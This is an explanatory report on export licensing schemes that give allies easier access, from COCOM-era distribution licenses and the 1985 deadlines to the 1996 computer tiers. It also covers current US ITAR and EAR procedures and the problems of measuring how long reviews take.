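# Trusted-partner export licensing: how tiered schemes have served allies, and where the delays came from

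## How export licensing works and what a trusted-partner tier changes

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government's permission. A license grants that permission, and an individual license covers one transaction or agreement. Governments impose these controls chiefly to keep military technology from rival states, but the same rules apply to allies, who can wait weeks or months for a license that nobody intends to refuse. Several governments have therefore set up trusted-partner tiers, which give certain countries, companies or projects easier access to a controlled technology. The practice goes back to Cold War licensing among Western allies. The newest cases concern AI chips and, since June 2026, frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

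The United States has two export control systems. The State Department controls military items on the US Munitions List under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which have their own list, the Commerce Control List.

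### One request from an allied ministry

Suppose an allied defense ministry wants forty replacement radar processors from an American manufacturer. The manufacturer usually has to apply for the export license, and the ministry has to wait on that application. Under the eCFR's *Subpart B—General Policies and Processes*, the general provisions of the ITAR, a foreign person normally cannot receive an export license, although a foreign government's office in the United States can.

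Before applying, the manufacturer must register with the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), the State Department's licensing office, and work out which list the processor is on. If the answer is unclear, the manufacturer can ask DDTC for a ruling. DDTC must give a preliminary response within ten working days. If 45 days pass without a final ruling, the manufacturer gains only the right to ask for faster handling. Figures for license processing leave out these steps because they come before the application.

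If the processor is a munitions item, the eCFR's *Part 123—Licenses for the Export and Temporary Import of Defense Articles*, the ITAR's licensing chapter, requires the manufacturer to attach a purchase order, contract, letter of intent or similar document to its application. If the ministry also wants training or design help, DDTC must approve a separate agreement, so one purchase can require two applications.

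*Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes how the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) reviews a license application. DDTC confirms that the application is complete and asks the department's regional and functional bureaus whether the sale fits US foreign policy. It may also check the buyer and refer the case to the Defense Technology Security Administration, a Pentagon office that assesses the risk of releasing the technology. If the sale is large enough to require notice to Congress, DDTC cannot issue the license until the congressional review period ends. Some of the delay occurs before other offices receive the case. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that DDTC took 7 days to refer cases to them in fiscal 2003 and 20 days in the first seven months of fiscal 2007.

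DDTC can approve the application, approve it with conditions, deny it, or return it without action because of a shortcoming the applicant can correct. Conditions might limit where the ministry stores the processors or who may repair them. The license lasts four years, or until the manufacturer has shipped the approved quantity. The invoice must name the country and the end user and warn that nobody may pass the goods on without US approval. US embassy staff may later inspect the processors under the Blue Lantern monitoring program, and the State Department can suspend or revoke the license without prior notice.

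Three years later, the ministry wants to give ten processors to a neighboring ally and send the rest to a local repair firm. Both are retransfers, in which the first foreign recipient of a controlled item passes it on, within the same country or to another. (The ITAR term for a transfer to another country is "reexport".) The ministry needs DDTC's written approval for both, and must supply the documents that a new export license would require, plus a description of the new user and use. A narrow exception allows a foreign manufacturer that has built US components into its own defense product to pass them to NATO, to a NATO government, or to the governments of Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand or South Korea without prior approval, provided among other things that the components are not "significant military equipment", a marked class of more sensitive items.

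### The dual-use route and its deadlines

Had the processor been on the Commerce Control List, the manufacturer would have applied to BIS, which shares the review with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the chapter of the EAR on processing applications, limits the whole procedure to 90 calendar days. That figure is exactly the sum of the limits on the separate steps, if the agencies carry a disagreement all the way up:

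| Step | Limit in days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to other agencies | 9 | 9 |
| The agencies recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| An agency may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| A committee of more senior officials votes | 11 | 69 |
| An agency may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| A board chaired by the Secretary of Commerce votes | 11 | 85 |
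| An agency may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

An undisputed application should therefore have all its recommendations by day 39.

A default rule sets what happens when a deadline passes without a decision, which can be automatic approval or continued waiting. US dual-use licensing has some of each. An agency that gives no reasoned recommendation within 30 days is treated as having no objection. But if BIS has not decided within the 90-day limit, the processing rules do not grant the license automatically. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely despite that limit.

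GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that officials from the reviewing agencies sometimes recommended denial only to trigger the dispute procedure, because it gave them information about the buyer that BIS had not otherwise made easy to reach. For an allied buyer, this practice adds weeks of delay unrelated to whether the buyer is trustworthy. The same officials regarded license conditions as critical to security, and the Defense Department identified seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions after the Operating Committee agreed to them. BIS acknowledged doing so for five and called those conditions redundant or irrelevant to the transaction.

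### When the seller is the US government

The ministry could also have bought the processors from the US government instead of the manufacturer. This would be a Foreign Military Sale, which does not go through the license system. The ITAR do not apply to such sales, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026).

A government-to-government sale follows its own procedure, which the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2025) lays out. The buyer's defense ministry sends a letter of request. A US military agency works out the price, schedule and terms, while other officials carry out the disclosure review, in which the military decides internally whether a technology or secret may go to a given foreign government. The State Department approves the case, and Congress is notified of large ones, generally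 30 days ahead for major defense equipment worth $14 million or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). The United States then issues a letter of offer, and after the ministry signs and pays a deposit, US officials place the orders. That last phase, which includes manufacture, usually takes longest.

A government sale also limits retransfer. The ministry would take its request to a different State Department team, which handles "third-party transfers". The manual of the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which runs these sales, allows blanket arrangements when one European country buys on behalf of a named group. A February 2026 executive order gave the Secretary of State 60 days to submit a plan to reduce the third-party transfer process, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Seeks to Establish America First Arms Transfer Strategy*.

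Licensing reform can help only with trade that requires a license. A State Department official testified in 2023 that the "vast majority" of US–Australian defense trade took the government-to-government route, where there are no licenses to waive.

### Four ways of drawing the tier

Most tiers work through an exemption, a standing rule that lets a defined class of exports go without a license. Dual-use rules call this a "license exception", which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740* defines as an authorization to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need a license. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), the rule that created the AUKUS exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom, stresses that the exemption frees exporters only from having to obtain a license or similar approval beforehand. Registration, record-keeping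 and penalties still apply, and anyone passing an item outside the three countries still needs approval first.

The simplest tier is a list of countries. It takes little administration, and buyers in a listed country don't have to join anything. But it treats every recipient in that country alike, so governments often add a further test. Canada's exemption from munitions licensing, for instance, covers only Canadian public authorities and persons registered with the Canadian government.

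A government can instead vet recipients one at a time. A company or agency that passes becomes an approved user and may receive controlled items without individual licenses. BIS does this for dual-use goods through its validated end-user program, whose rules set a 30-day limit for deciding on requests to join. Approved users need not be in allied countries. The program included three facilities in China until BIS removed them at the end of 2025, according to *BIS Export Controls*, a review by the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

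Project tiers apply to a specific program and don't cover a partner's other purchases. Under the ITAR, DDTC can issue one long-lasting authorization for a whole weapons program involving NATO members, Australia, Japan or Sweden, instead of a license for each part and drawing. The F-35 fighter is the usual example.

The most demanding design requires the partner's legislature to change its export laws before the first shipment. Under a provision of the Arms Export Control Act, the President can exempt a country from licensing requirements if it has signed a binding agreement and its export controls are "at least comparable" to the American ones. US officials can then stop checking each retransfer, on the reasoning that the partner's officials would block the same ones they would.

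Real schemes mix these designs, and nearly all have a list of excluded items, which stay under individual licensing even for trusted partners. The length of that list matters as much as who is in the tier, because a ministry that mostly buys excluded items gains little from its status.

### Measuring the wait

A tier can shorten one kind of delay and add another, so it helps to measure them separately. Set-up time runs from the decision to create a scheme until partners can use it. Enrollment time is how long it takes to vet and admit a partner. Review time runs from a license application to a decision, and it still applies to trusted partners for everything on the excluded-items list. Retransfer approvals also need to be counted and timed, because a fast first delivery is less useful to an air force that cannot send the part out for repair.

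Governments mainly publish figures for review time, and these need careful interpretation. In its *Annual Report to Congress*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported an average of 62 days for 2025, up from 60 in 2024, and described this as well within the 90-day limit. The average in fiscal 2023 was 38 days.

An application can take more than 90 days and still meet the 90-day limit, because the processing rules stop the clock during some steps. It stops while the applicant answers questions, while officials check the buyer abroad (if they meet set deadlines), and while the United States consults another government or seeks its assurances about end use. An application that took 130 days, 50 of them on these steps, would count as taking 80.

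Returned applications distort the official figures more. When an applicant resubmits an application that BIS returned without action, BIS counts it as new. If each review takes 30 days and fixing the application takes 20, the buyer waits 80 days, but the official figures show two 30-day reviews. Returns are common even for close allies. According to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Denied Just 3 Korea Export Applications Over Last 3 Years* (2025), a State Department official put the average for South Korean cases at 39 days, slightly below the overall average of 43, yet DDTC had returned nearly 28% of the applications without action. On the dual-use side, Marine Link reported that BIS denied 2% of 37,943 applications in fiscal 2023, and Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported that it approved 85%. BIS therefore neither approved nor denied about 13%,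 or nearly 5,000 applications, so a low denial rate is weak evidence that partners get the licenses they request.

Agencies also report different kinds of average. A few very long cases can raise the mean well above the median, which is the wait of the middle case. For one small category of request, retroactive permission to file a patent application abroad, the USPTO's *Retroactive foreign filing licenses petitions* gives a mean of 106 days and a median of 56. BIS and DDTC report means. DSCA's *FMS Metrics* gives medians for government sales, between 56 and 63 days in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, and counts only requests that already meet its criteria for action. Those figures and the 62 days from BIS therefore don't show that the two routes are equally fast. The UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* more usefully gives the share of applications finished within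 20 and 60 working days. In early 2026, 78% of standard applications in the older of the government's two computer systems were finished within 60 working days.

An average over all destinations also doesn't show how long licenses for allies take, and one over completed cases omits every application still waiting. Chip export licenses for allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a 2026 survey by CSIS, a Washington research institute, found much longer waits, with 56% of respondents reporting average reviews of more than 180 days. The survey covers 31 firms, mostly large and mostly in semiconductors, reached through trade associations with an interest in the results, and it cannot separate allied destinations from China.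 It shows that some exporters wait much longer than the official mean, but not how long licenses for a typical ally take. A bill in the U.S. Congress, *119 HR 8289*, would provide some of the missing data by requiring both mean and median times, counted from first submission, and the number of applications on hold or returned.

### What the control is supposed to achieve

A licensing scheme should be judged on whether it serves the purpose of the control, as well as on its speed. That purpose includes two aims that can be tested against evidence. The first is to prevent diversion, which means the passing of a controlled item to a user or country that the control was meant to exclude. In a case brought in March 2026, US prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion in servers were diverted to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The second aim is to keep a say over retransfer, and it can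 fail even when nothing is diverted. If a ministry gives its radar processors to a friendly neighbor without asking, for example, the United States has lost its say over where they go.

Evidence on diversion is thin. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in fiscal 2025 and completed 1,840 end-use checks, only 54 of them before a license decision. For munitions, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* (2026) lists the leading causes of unfavorable Blue Lantern findings as refusal to cooperate (55 cases), unreliable parties or derogatory information (29), and officials' inability to confirm an order or receipt (20). Most of these are warning signs, not proof of diversion. Exempt exports are even harder to judge, because the government receives no application beforehand and the exporter keeps the records. If few leaks from a trusted tier are known,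 that may be because few occurred or because few checks were made.

Any licensing system makes two kinds of mistake. It refuses or delays transfers that were safe, and it allows some that were not. Checking everything more slowly reduces unsafe approvals at the price of more harm to safe trade. Let *p* be the chance that a transfer ends in diversion, *H* the harm if it does, *d* the share of bad transfers that a review would catch, and *C* the cost of the review, including the delay. Reviewing the transfer is worthwhile when

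*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*.

In an invented example, a review costs $50,000 and catches half of all bad transfers of an item that would do $100 million of damage in the wrong hands. If one transfer in a hundred goes astray, the review saves $500,000 on average, well above its cost. For a partner with a one in ten thousand chance of a bad transfer, it saves $5,000, a tenth of its cost. But if the item could do $10 billion of damage, reviewing a transfer to that same partner saves $500,000. This is the case for both exempting trusted partners and having an excluded-items list.

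The weak point is *p*, because nobody knows it well and the tier itself can change it. Once a country no longer needs licenses, a smuggler has a reason to set up a company there. Vetting users by name and requiring equivalent controls are both meant to keep *p* low without a license, but each takes the partner time. Strictness also creates a security risk. Exporters in the CSIS survey described customers looking for suppliers outside US licensing, and when an ally buys a processor with no American content, Washington has no control over where it goes next.

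## Cold War licensing among Western allies, 1949–1994

In 1949, without a treaty, the United States and its allies set up COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to agree on what to keep from the Soviet bloc. By 1990 it had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They kept three common lists, for munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study by the US National Academies, describes how the industrial list worked. A member that wanted to sell the most sensitive goods to the bloc had to ask the committee, and a single objection could stop the sale. For the least sensitive goods, members could decide alone and notify the others. Each government did its own licensing and enforcement.

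Most COCOM members rarely restricted sales of the listed industrial goods to countries outside the bloc, but the United States restricted them even to other COCOM countries. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of the 1987 study *Balancing the National Interest*, traces this to American officials' fear early in the Cold War that goods sold to friendly countries would end up in the East. The United States also controlled many items that COCOM did not, mostly ones that only American firms could make, and required foreign buyers to get its permission before re-exporting them. Allies that depended on the Marshall Plan and American protection were in no position to object. Canada was the exception, because it and the United States had dropped nearly all licensing between them after a 1941 declaration.

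By the 1980s the United States had lost its technological monopoly but still required export licenses. The system was meant to keep technology from Moscow, yet officials spent much of their effort on sales to allies. Merrill estimated in *Operation and Effects of U.S. Export Licensing for National Security Purposes*, an appendix to the 1987 study, that about $62 billion of American manufactured exports, nearly 40% of the total, went out under government-approved licenses in 1985. In a sample of individual applications from June 1986, 46% were for COCOM countries other than Canada and 3% were for the Soviet bloc.

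### Distribution licenses for repeat customers

Companies that shipped the same products repeatedly could apply for a distribution license, which lasted two years and let an approved exporter send unlimited quantities of specified goods to approved foreign distributors and customers. Distributors could resell the goods within an agreed territory without seeking U.S. approval each time. In the *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985*, the U.S. Congress directed the Commerce Department to grant these licenses primarily on the basis of the exporter's and its foreign customers' reliability in preventing diversion. This was an early approved-user scheme, open to buyers in allied and other non-communist countries. The most sensitive dual-use goods still required individual licenses.

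One distribution license could replace hundreds of individual licenses. Merrill counted about 650 distribution licenses covering some 20,000 approved foreign recipients, with some companies counted more than once. He put exports under these licenses at $22 billion in 1985, an extrapolation from a survey of license holders, compared with $36 billion under individual licenses. The Commerce Department estimated exports under distribution licenses at $12–15 billion, using shipping documents that left out electronic filings.

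In the late 1970s the department had almost stopped auditing these licenses. In May 1985 it tightened the rules, requiring foreign recipients for the first time to set up their own compliance programs, with trained staff, customer checks and records open to US inspectors. A year later, license holders in Merrill's survey had lost or removed 1,175 of their 3,686 foreign recipients. Among the departures with a stated reason, about half were unrelated to the new rules, and 40% were due to the expense of compliance or a refusal to comply. Most of those recipients kept buying under other arrangements, but 65% of the license holders expected to need more individual licenses as a result, and these took longer to get.

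### The 1985 deadline

Congress used the same 1985 law to shorten the wait for individual licenses. It ended the license requirement for exports to COCOM members of goods that a member could sell even to the Soviet bloc just by notifying the others. For other COCOM-controlled goods, it set a deadline after which license applications were approved automatically.

From November 1985, an individual license took effect 15 working days after the exporter filed, unless the Commerce Department had already decided the case or had told the exporter that it needed more time. An extension gave the department until the thirtieth working day, when the license took effect unless the department had approved it on other terms, denied it, or notified the exporter that it should be denied. Other agencies had to meet the same deadlines, and the department had to treat a late agency as having no objection. The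 rule helped exporters much more than the present 90-day limit does, because they could ship if the department missed its deadline.

The automatic-approval rule had gaps. A notice of proposed denial was enough to prevent automatic approval, even though the exporter then had at least 30 days to respond before the denial became final. The rule also excluded items that only the United States controlled and applications for distribution licenses, which could take months for a newcomer.

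Some critics thought the law went too far. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* said it further weakened controls and limited the President's power to enforce them. It argued more broadly that the United States paid twice for technology that reached the Soviet military, once to develop it and again to offset it.

The exemption for low-level goods was slow to have an effect because many exporters did not use it. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, another chapter of the 1987 study, reports that six months after the exemption began, 17% of sampled applications were for exports that no longer needed a license. The regulations ran to more than 570 pages, and cautious companies applied anyway. Commerce officials found it easier to process these applications than to return them with an explanation, and took an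 average of 19 days to approve them.

### How long allied buyers waited

The 1991 study gives the Commerce Department's average review times for exports to COCOM countries, in business days:

| Year | Commerce decided alone | Commerce consulted other agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 14 | 35 |
| 1986 | 10 | 26 |
| 1987 | 5 | 19 |
| 1988 | 5 | 42 |
| 1989 | 4 | 49 |

Both averages fell after the deadline came in. Then the average for cases that went to other agencies more than doubled, to well over the legal maximum of 30 working days. The gaps described above may partly explain the increase, because some of these cases went to other agencies for foreign policy reasons and may not have fallen under the COCOM deadline. The mix of cases probably changed too. As exemptions removed routine exports from licensing, the applications that still went to other agencies would have been harder on average,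 and the National Academies describe them as likely to be very sensitive. A successful exemption can therefore raise the average time for the cases that remain.

It is hard to tell how often officials missed the deadline itself. The 1985 law required quarterly reports to Congress on applications that exceeded the ordinary time limits, but those limits did not apply to COCOM cases. Perhaps legislators assumed that automatic approval would prevent overdue allied cases.

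The long waits affected a small share of applications. In early 1986, applications to export to COCOM countries took 14 days on average. They took 13 days when Commerce decided alone and 31 when it consulted other agencies. Those averages imply that about 6% of applications went to other agencies, although rounding means the true share could be anywhere from almost none to 11%.

Buyers waited longer than these figures suggest, because the department counted only the days it had the application. Merrill also measured the full time between an exporter sending an application and receiving an answer. By that measure, the average across all destinations was 54 days instead of 27. For trade between Western countries, large firms waited 35 days and small firms 46. Exporters in other COCOM countries generally had an easier time. Japan's trade ministry usually answered applications for exports to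 Western destinations within two or three days, and it had often signaled its view while the company was still negotiating the sale.

American reviewers took almost as long to process low-level goods as sensitive ones. In the June 1986 sample, low-level goods bound for COCOM countries took 19 days, while multilaterally controlled goods too sensitive for a distribution license took 23. Across all destinations, two-thirds of applications were for goods that COCOM members could sell to China without the committee's approval. The National Academies concluded that this volume of minor cases kept officials from concentrating on the important ones.

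The delays and paperwork seem to have cost American exporters some sales. When the Commerce Department freed a group of laboratory instruments from licensing in 1984, exports of them to COCOM countries rose about 7% above the level that Merrill's statistical model predicted. After the department restored the requirement, they fell about 12% below it. These estimates rest on only about 30 quarters of data and are statistically weak, but their direction is consistent with what companies told the 1987 panel. Of those surveyed, 38% had customers who said they would prefer a non-American supplier to avoid US controls. *Finding Common Ground* later attributed industry's complaints about lost business almost entirely to rules that America's COCOM partners did not impose.

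By the late 1980s, an exemption covered nearly all dual-use goods under national security controls if the buyer was a government agency in a COCOM or cooperating country. The State Department had no equivalent exemptions or bulk licenses for munitions, and the 1985 deadline did not apply to them. Its munitions reviews averaged 61 business days in 1987 and 49 in 1989 across all destinations, so an allied defense ministry could wait more than two months for American missile parts even though it could buy an American computer with little delay.

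### Equal treatment for countries outside COCOM

Soviet buyers could also obtain Western goods through neutral and newly industrializing countries. Section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act, which Congress strengthened in 1985, required the Commerce Department to treat exports to one of these countries like exports to COCOM members if the country agreed to export restrictions "comparable in practice" to COCOM's. Those exports then qualified for the low-level exemption and the 15-day deadline. COCOM defined an adequate system by five elements: documents proving that imports had arrived, control over re-exports, control over the country's own sensitive products, cooperation with checks on buyers, and help with enforcement.

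Although the statute promised equal treatment, American officials used the benefits as bargaining tools and granted them one at a time. Switzerland and Finland received the 15-day deadline in August 1987, two years after the law passed, and Austria received it in March 1988. The Swiss and Finns had to wait until July 1989 before they could re-export most American goods to COCOM countries without prior approval. By December 1990, Sweden and Singapore had some of the exemptions but still lacked the deadline. South Korea signed an agreement in 1987 and its parliament ratified it in 1989, but the first benefits were not due until late 1990.

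Enrollment took these countries years and saved them days or weeks on each license. Only the United States offered this benefit; COCOM as a whole offered no trade benefits to countries that cooperated and imposed no real penalty on those that refused. The United States later returned to the idea of exempting states with equivalent controls, in both munitions and dual-use licensing.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

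COCOM depended on each member to police its own exporters. In 1987 it became public that Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, had sold the Soviet Union high-precision milling machines that COCOM rules barred. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, had supplied the computer controls. Toshiba Machine had obtained permission by describing the machines to Japanese officials as a simpler model. US officials said the machines would help Soviet shipyards make quieter submarine propellers.

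The case exposed a serious weakness in partners' enforcement. Japan and Norway, both close allies, had let a prohibited sale go through, one of them relying on a false description. Enforcement was weak elsewhere too. According to the National Academies, US officials still reported in 1991 that other COCOM governments generally helped with American investigations but seldom started their own. COCOM also had no common way of identifying suspicious buyers.

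The Toshiba-Kongsberg case is weak evidence about US licensing of exports to allies. The machines were Japanese, their controls were Norwegian, and the sale went directly to the Soviet Union, so a longer American review of a computer bound for Tokyo would not have stopped it. Nor did the machines leave Japan under its quick licensing for exports to Western countries. The case was indirectly relevant because officials who miss a false description of a Japanese machine might also miss a false description of an American machine passing through Japan. That was a reason to assume a higher chance of diversion from Japan and Norway.

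American re-export rules were a poor safeguard against that risk. Most COCOM governments considered the rules an intrusion on their sovereignty and refused to help enforce them. In a sample from three major COCOM countries, between 87% and 98% of applications for US permission to re-export came from affiliates of American companies. Independent foreign firms handled a large share of American goods, so the National Academies inferred that many of these firms did not know the rules or ignored them. Where the goods were also on COCOM's lists, an ally's own export license already covered any sale to the East.

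How much controlled technology leaked through allies is unknown. The Farewell documents, Soviet records that French intelligence obtained, indicated that 70% of the Western items Soviet agencies sought and acquired were under some form of export control. The share was the same in 1981–85 as in 1976–80, when Western controls were looser. But the agencies met only about a third of their requirements each year, and Western intelligence estimated that they paid at least twice the market price for what they bought illegally. Controls evidently made acquisition slower and more expensive. These figures do not show whether licensing exports to COCOM partners contributed to this effect.

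### The attempt at license-free trade

After the scandal, COCOM tried to raise enforcement to a common standard so that its members could trade with one another more freely. A working group began on the standard in January 1988, and in June 1990 the members promised to meet it in full by April 1991. Congress had meanwhile directed the President to certify COCOM countries with adequate controls, which would have freed most exports to them from licensing. When *Finding Common Ground* appeared in 1991, the executive branch had not certified any.

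In June 1990 the Commerce Department proposed a license exemption for nearly all dual-use goods going to COCOM countries. Members agreed in principle that some items should stay under license until the common standard was in place. The United States wanted one common list of items excluded from the exemption, while most other members wanted each country to choose its own. The U.S. exemption was still not final in December 1990.

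As the Soviet bloc was breaking up, COCOM agreed in June 1990 to drop 30 of the 116 categories on its industrial list. That removed licensing delays for both partners and former adversaries. COCOM dissolved on March 31, 1994. The Bureau of Export Administration (1994), then the Commerce Department's licensing office, recorded the dissolution in a rule that aligned American controls with the committee's last changes.

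## Country tiers for high-performance computers, 1995–2001

After COCOM ended, the United States kept its own controls on powerful computers, which can help design nuclear weapons, aircraft and submarines as well as forecast the weather. In October 1995 President Clinton announced a new system that would base license requirements on the buyer's country and the computer's speed. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) put it into effect on January 22, 1996. Allied governments had nothing to sign or enact, and the system took only 108 days to set up. The rule placed every country in one of four tiers, a design that US officials used again for AI chips in 2025.

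### Four tiers and a speed limit

The rule expressed a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The figure indicates what a machine could do in principle, not how fast it would run a particular program. A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip rated about 408 MTOPS, so 2,000 MTOPS was equivalent to about five of them and 10,000 to about 25. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) gives the original limits:

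| Tier | Countries | Exporters needed a license above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico, Turkey and Western Europe | No limit |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Poland, South Africa and most of Latin America | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and Saudi Arabia | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers and weapons programs |
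| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Almost all exports barred |

Officials assigned countries to tiers based on their weapons programs, export controls, membership in non-proliferation agreements, relations with the United States, licensing history and any UN sanctions. A U.S. ally could therefore be placed below Tier 1. South Korea, a treaty ally that had agreed to COCOM-style controls in 1987, went into Tier 2, and Israel went into Tier 3 with China and Russia.

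### What allies could buy

A buyer in a Tier 1 country could buy an American computer of any speed without an individual license. For each machine of 2,000 MTOPS or more, the seller had to record the date, price, speed, intended use, final user and any reseller. Buyers could re-export computers to most of the former COCOM members and cooperating countries without asking permission. The US government could still block a sale if it suspected a link to nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programs.

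South Korea's lower tier seems to have hindered its buyers little at first. By September 1997 they had bought 331 high-performance computers, more than buyers in Japan or France, and the machines averaged about 3,400 MTOPS, well under the Tier 2 limit. Tier 2 countries together received only five machines above 13,000 MTOPS in that period, although the license requirement may have discouraged orders for faster machines. Israeli buyers had more difficulty. Of the 48 computers they received, 18 needed individual licenses, whereas about 96% of all American exports of such computers needed none.

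The change greatly reduced the number of licenses for high-performance computers, from 395 approved in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997. Over the same period, exports of these machines rose from about 300 to 3,330, even though the later count left out the slowest models. GAO cautioned that the new rules might not fully explain these shifts. The Commerce Department also approved a smaller share of applications, 86% in 1995 and 34% in 1997, when exporters withdrew most of the rest.

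Tier 1 buyers took 72% of the exports, so most of the trade passed without prior review. GAO could not determine whether any of these computers had been improperly re-exported, and officials in Germany and the United Kingdom said they did not enforce American re-export rules on unlicensed computers. Exporters' records were of limited help because some companies had listed resellers as the final users.

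### The sales that led to the notification law

Exporters could ship computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to civilian customers in Tier 3 countries without a license, but they had to decide for themselves whether a customer was civilian. This was especially difficult in China, where sometimes only the US government had the information needed to tell civilian and military users apart.

According to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999), exporters shipped several computers without licenses in 1997 to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. One Russian laboratory received 17 of them. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations in July 1998 and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. The weakness was in letting sellers judge their own customers in the countries of most concern, since these computers were not diverted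 through an allied country.

Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 1998, which became law on November 18, 1997. Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian user in Tier 3. The department also had to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it arrived in a Tier 3 country, whether or not the exporter had needed a license.

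### The ten-day review

The notification procedure began on February 3, 1998. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) describes a later version. The bureau had 24 hours from registering a notice to send it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which had nine days to object. Unlike in ordinary licensing, questions did not pause the countdown. A written objection from any agency turned the notice into a license application. If none objected, the bureau confirmed this and the exporter could ship on the eleventh day.

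Under this default rule, an agency that missed the deadline could no longer use the notice to require a license. But an objection could add months. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of its report on the controls in force in 1998, says license approvals for Tier 3 countries "routinely take more than ninety days".

GAO examined the 938 exports that companies proposed under this procedure between February 3, 1998, and March 19, 1999. The agencies let 828 (88%) go ahead without a license. They required license applications for 101, and Commerce sent back nine notices, mostly because information was missing. Of the 101 applications, Commerce approved 16, denied six and returned 79 without action, which in effect blocked those sales. Some exporters then substituted a computer below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no license.

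Reviewers used information that the sellers often lacked. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which took part in the reviews until it merged with the State Department in 1999, objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications customers because it believed the buyers had close ties to the military. Nine of the objections concerned customers that had already received American computers without a license. The Commerce Department pointed out that these nine were only 2.6% of the earlier unlicensed exports, but GAO took them as evidence that the new procedure was finding suspect buyers.

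In *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000), a House Committee on Armed Services hearing, Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control gave examples of blocked sales. They included a $250,000 computer for the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, which ran plutonium-producing reactors, and a $348,000 computer for China's Harbin Institute of Technology, which made rocket casings. But the 101 objections are not a count of prevented diversions, because an objection required only a suspicion about the buyer, and most of the 21 concerning India arose from sanctions the United States imposed after India's nuclear tests in May 1998.

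The procedure sometimes applied to sales to partners of the United States. The agencies cleared 82 of the 95 notices for Israel but required licenses for ten, and Commerce returned all ten applications without action. Even a few sales to Tier 1 countries needed a notice, because the computer would pass through an intermediary in a Tier 3 country or travel on a ship entering such a country's waters. The agencies cleared 11 of these notices for Norway, three for Australia and two for Belgium. The only notice for Germany became a license application, which Commerce returned.

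### Checks after delivery

GAO's figures for fiscal 1998 cover the law's first year, from November 18, 1997, to November 17, 1998. Exporters sent 390 computers that required a check, and Commerce completed checks on 104, or 27%. All 104 results were favorable, meaning that an official had seen the machine and found nothing inconsistent with the license or exemption. An unfinished check revealed that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user, apparently in violation of US rules, and Commerce opened an investigation.

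Most of the uncompleted checks were in China, where officials completed one out of 191. China did not allow such visits until it reached an arrangement with the United States in June 1998, and it still refused them for 105 computers that had arrived before then. Another 82 arrived later but lacked a Chinese end-user certificate, which the arrangement required for a visit but American rules did not yet require exporters to obtain. In all other countries, Commerce completed 103 of 199 checks. The perfect record among completed checks is weak evidence about diversion, because only one of those checks was in China, the largest Tier 3 buyer.

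Inspectors making these checks could confirm that a computer was in the right building but could not easily tell what it was calculating. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that users could readily hide what a machine was doing, and that the inspectors had no computer-specific training. Properly examining a machine's internal data would have required experts and been costly and intrusive. Britain, France and Germany did not let American officials carry out such visits on their territory, but did the checks themselves and passed on the results.

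Commerce complained that the mandatory visits took staff away from investigations and would soon become impossible as fast computers grew cheaper. It could not name any other check it had dropped as a result, or say when the visits would become unmanageable.

### Waiting for the limits to change

Changing the speed limits took much longer than the ten-day review. In 1995 officials aimed for a policy that would last 18 to 24 months, but they did not announce the next change until July 1999, three and a half years after the tiers took effect. Under the 1998 law, the President also had to send Congress a report justifying the change and wait 180 days before he could raise the level at which exporters had to give notice.

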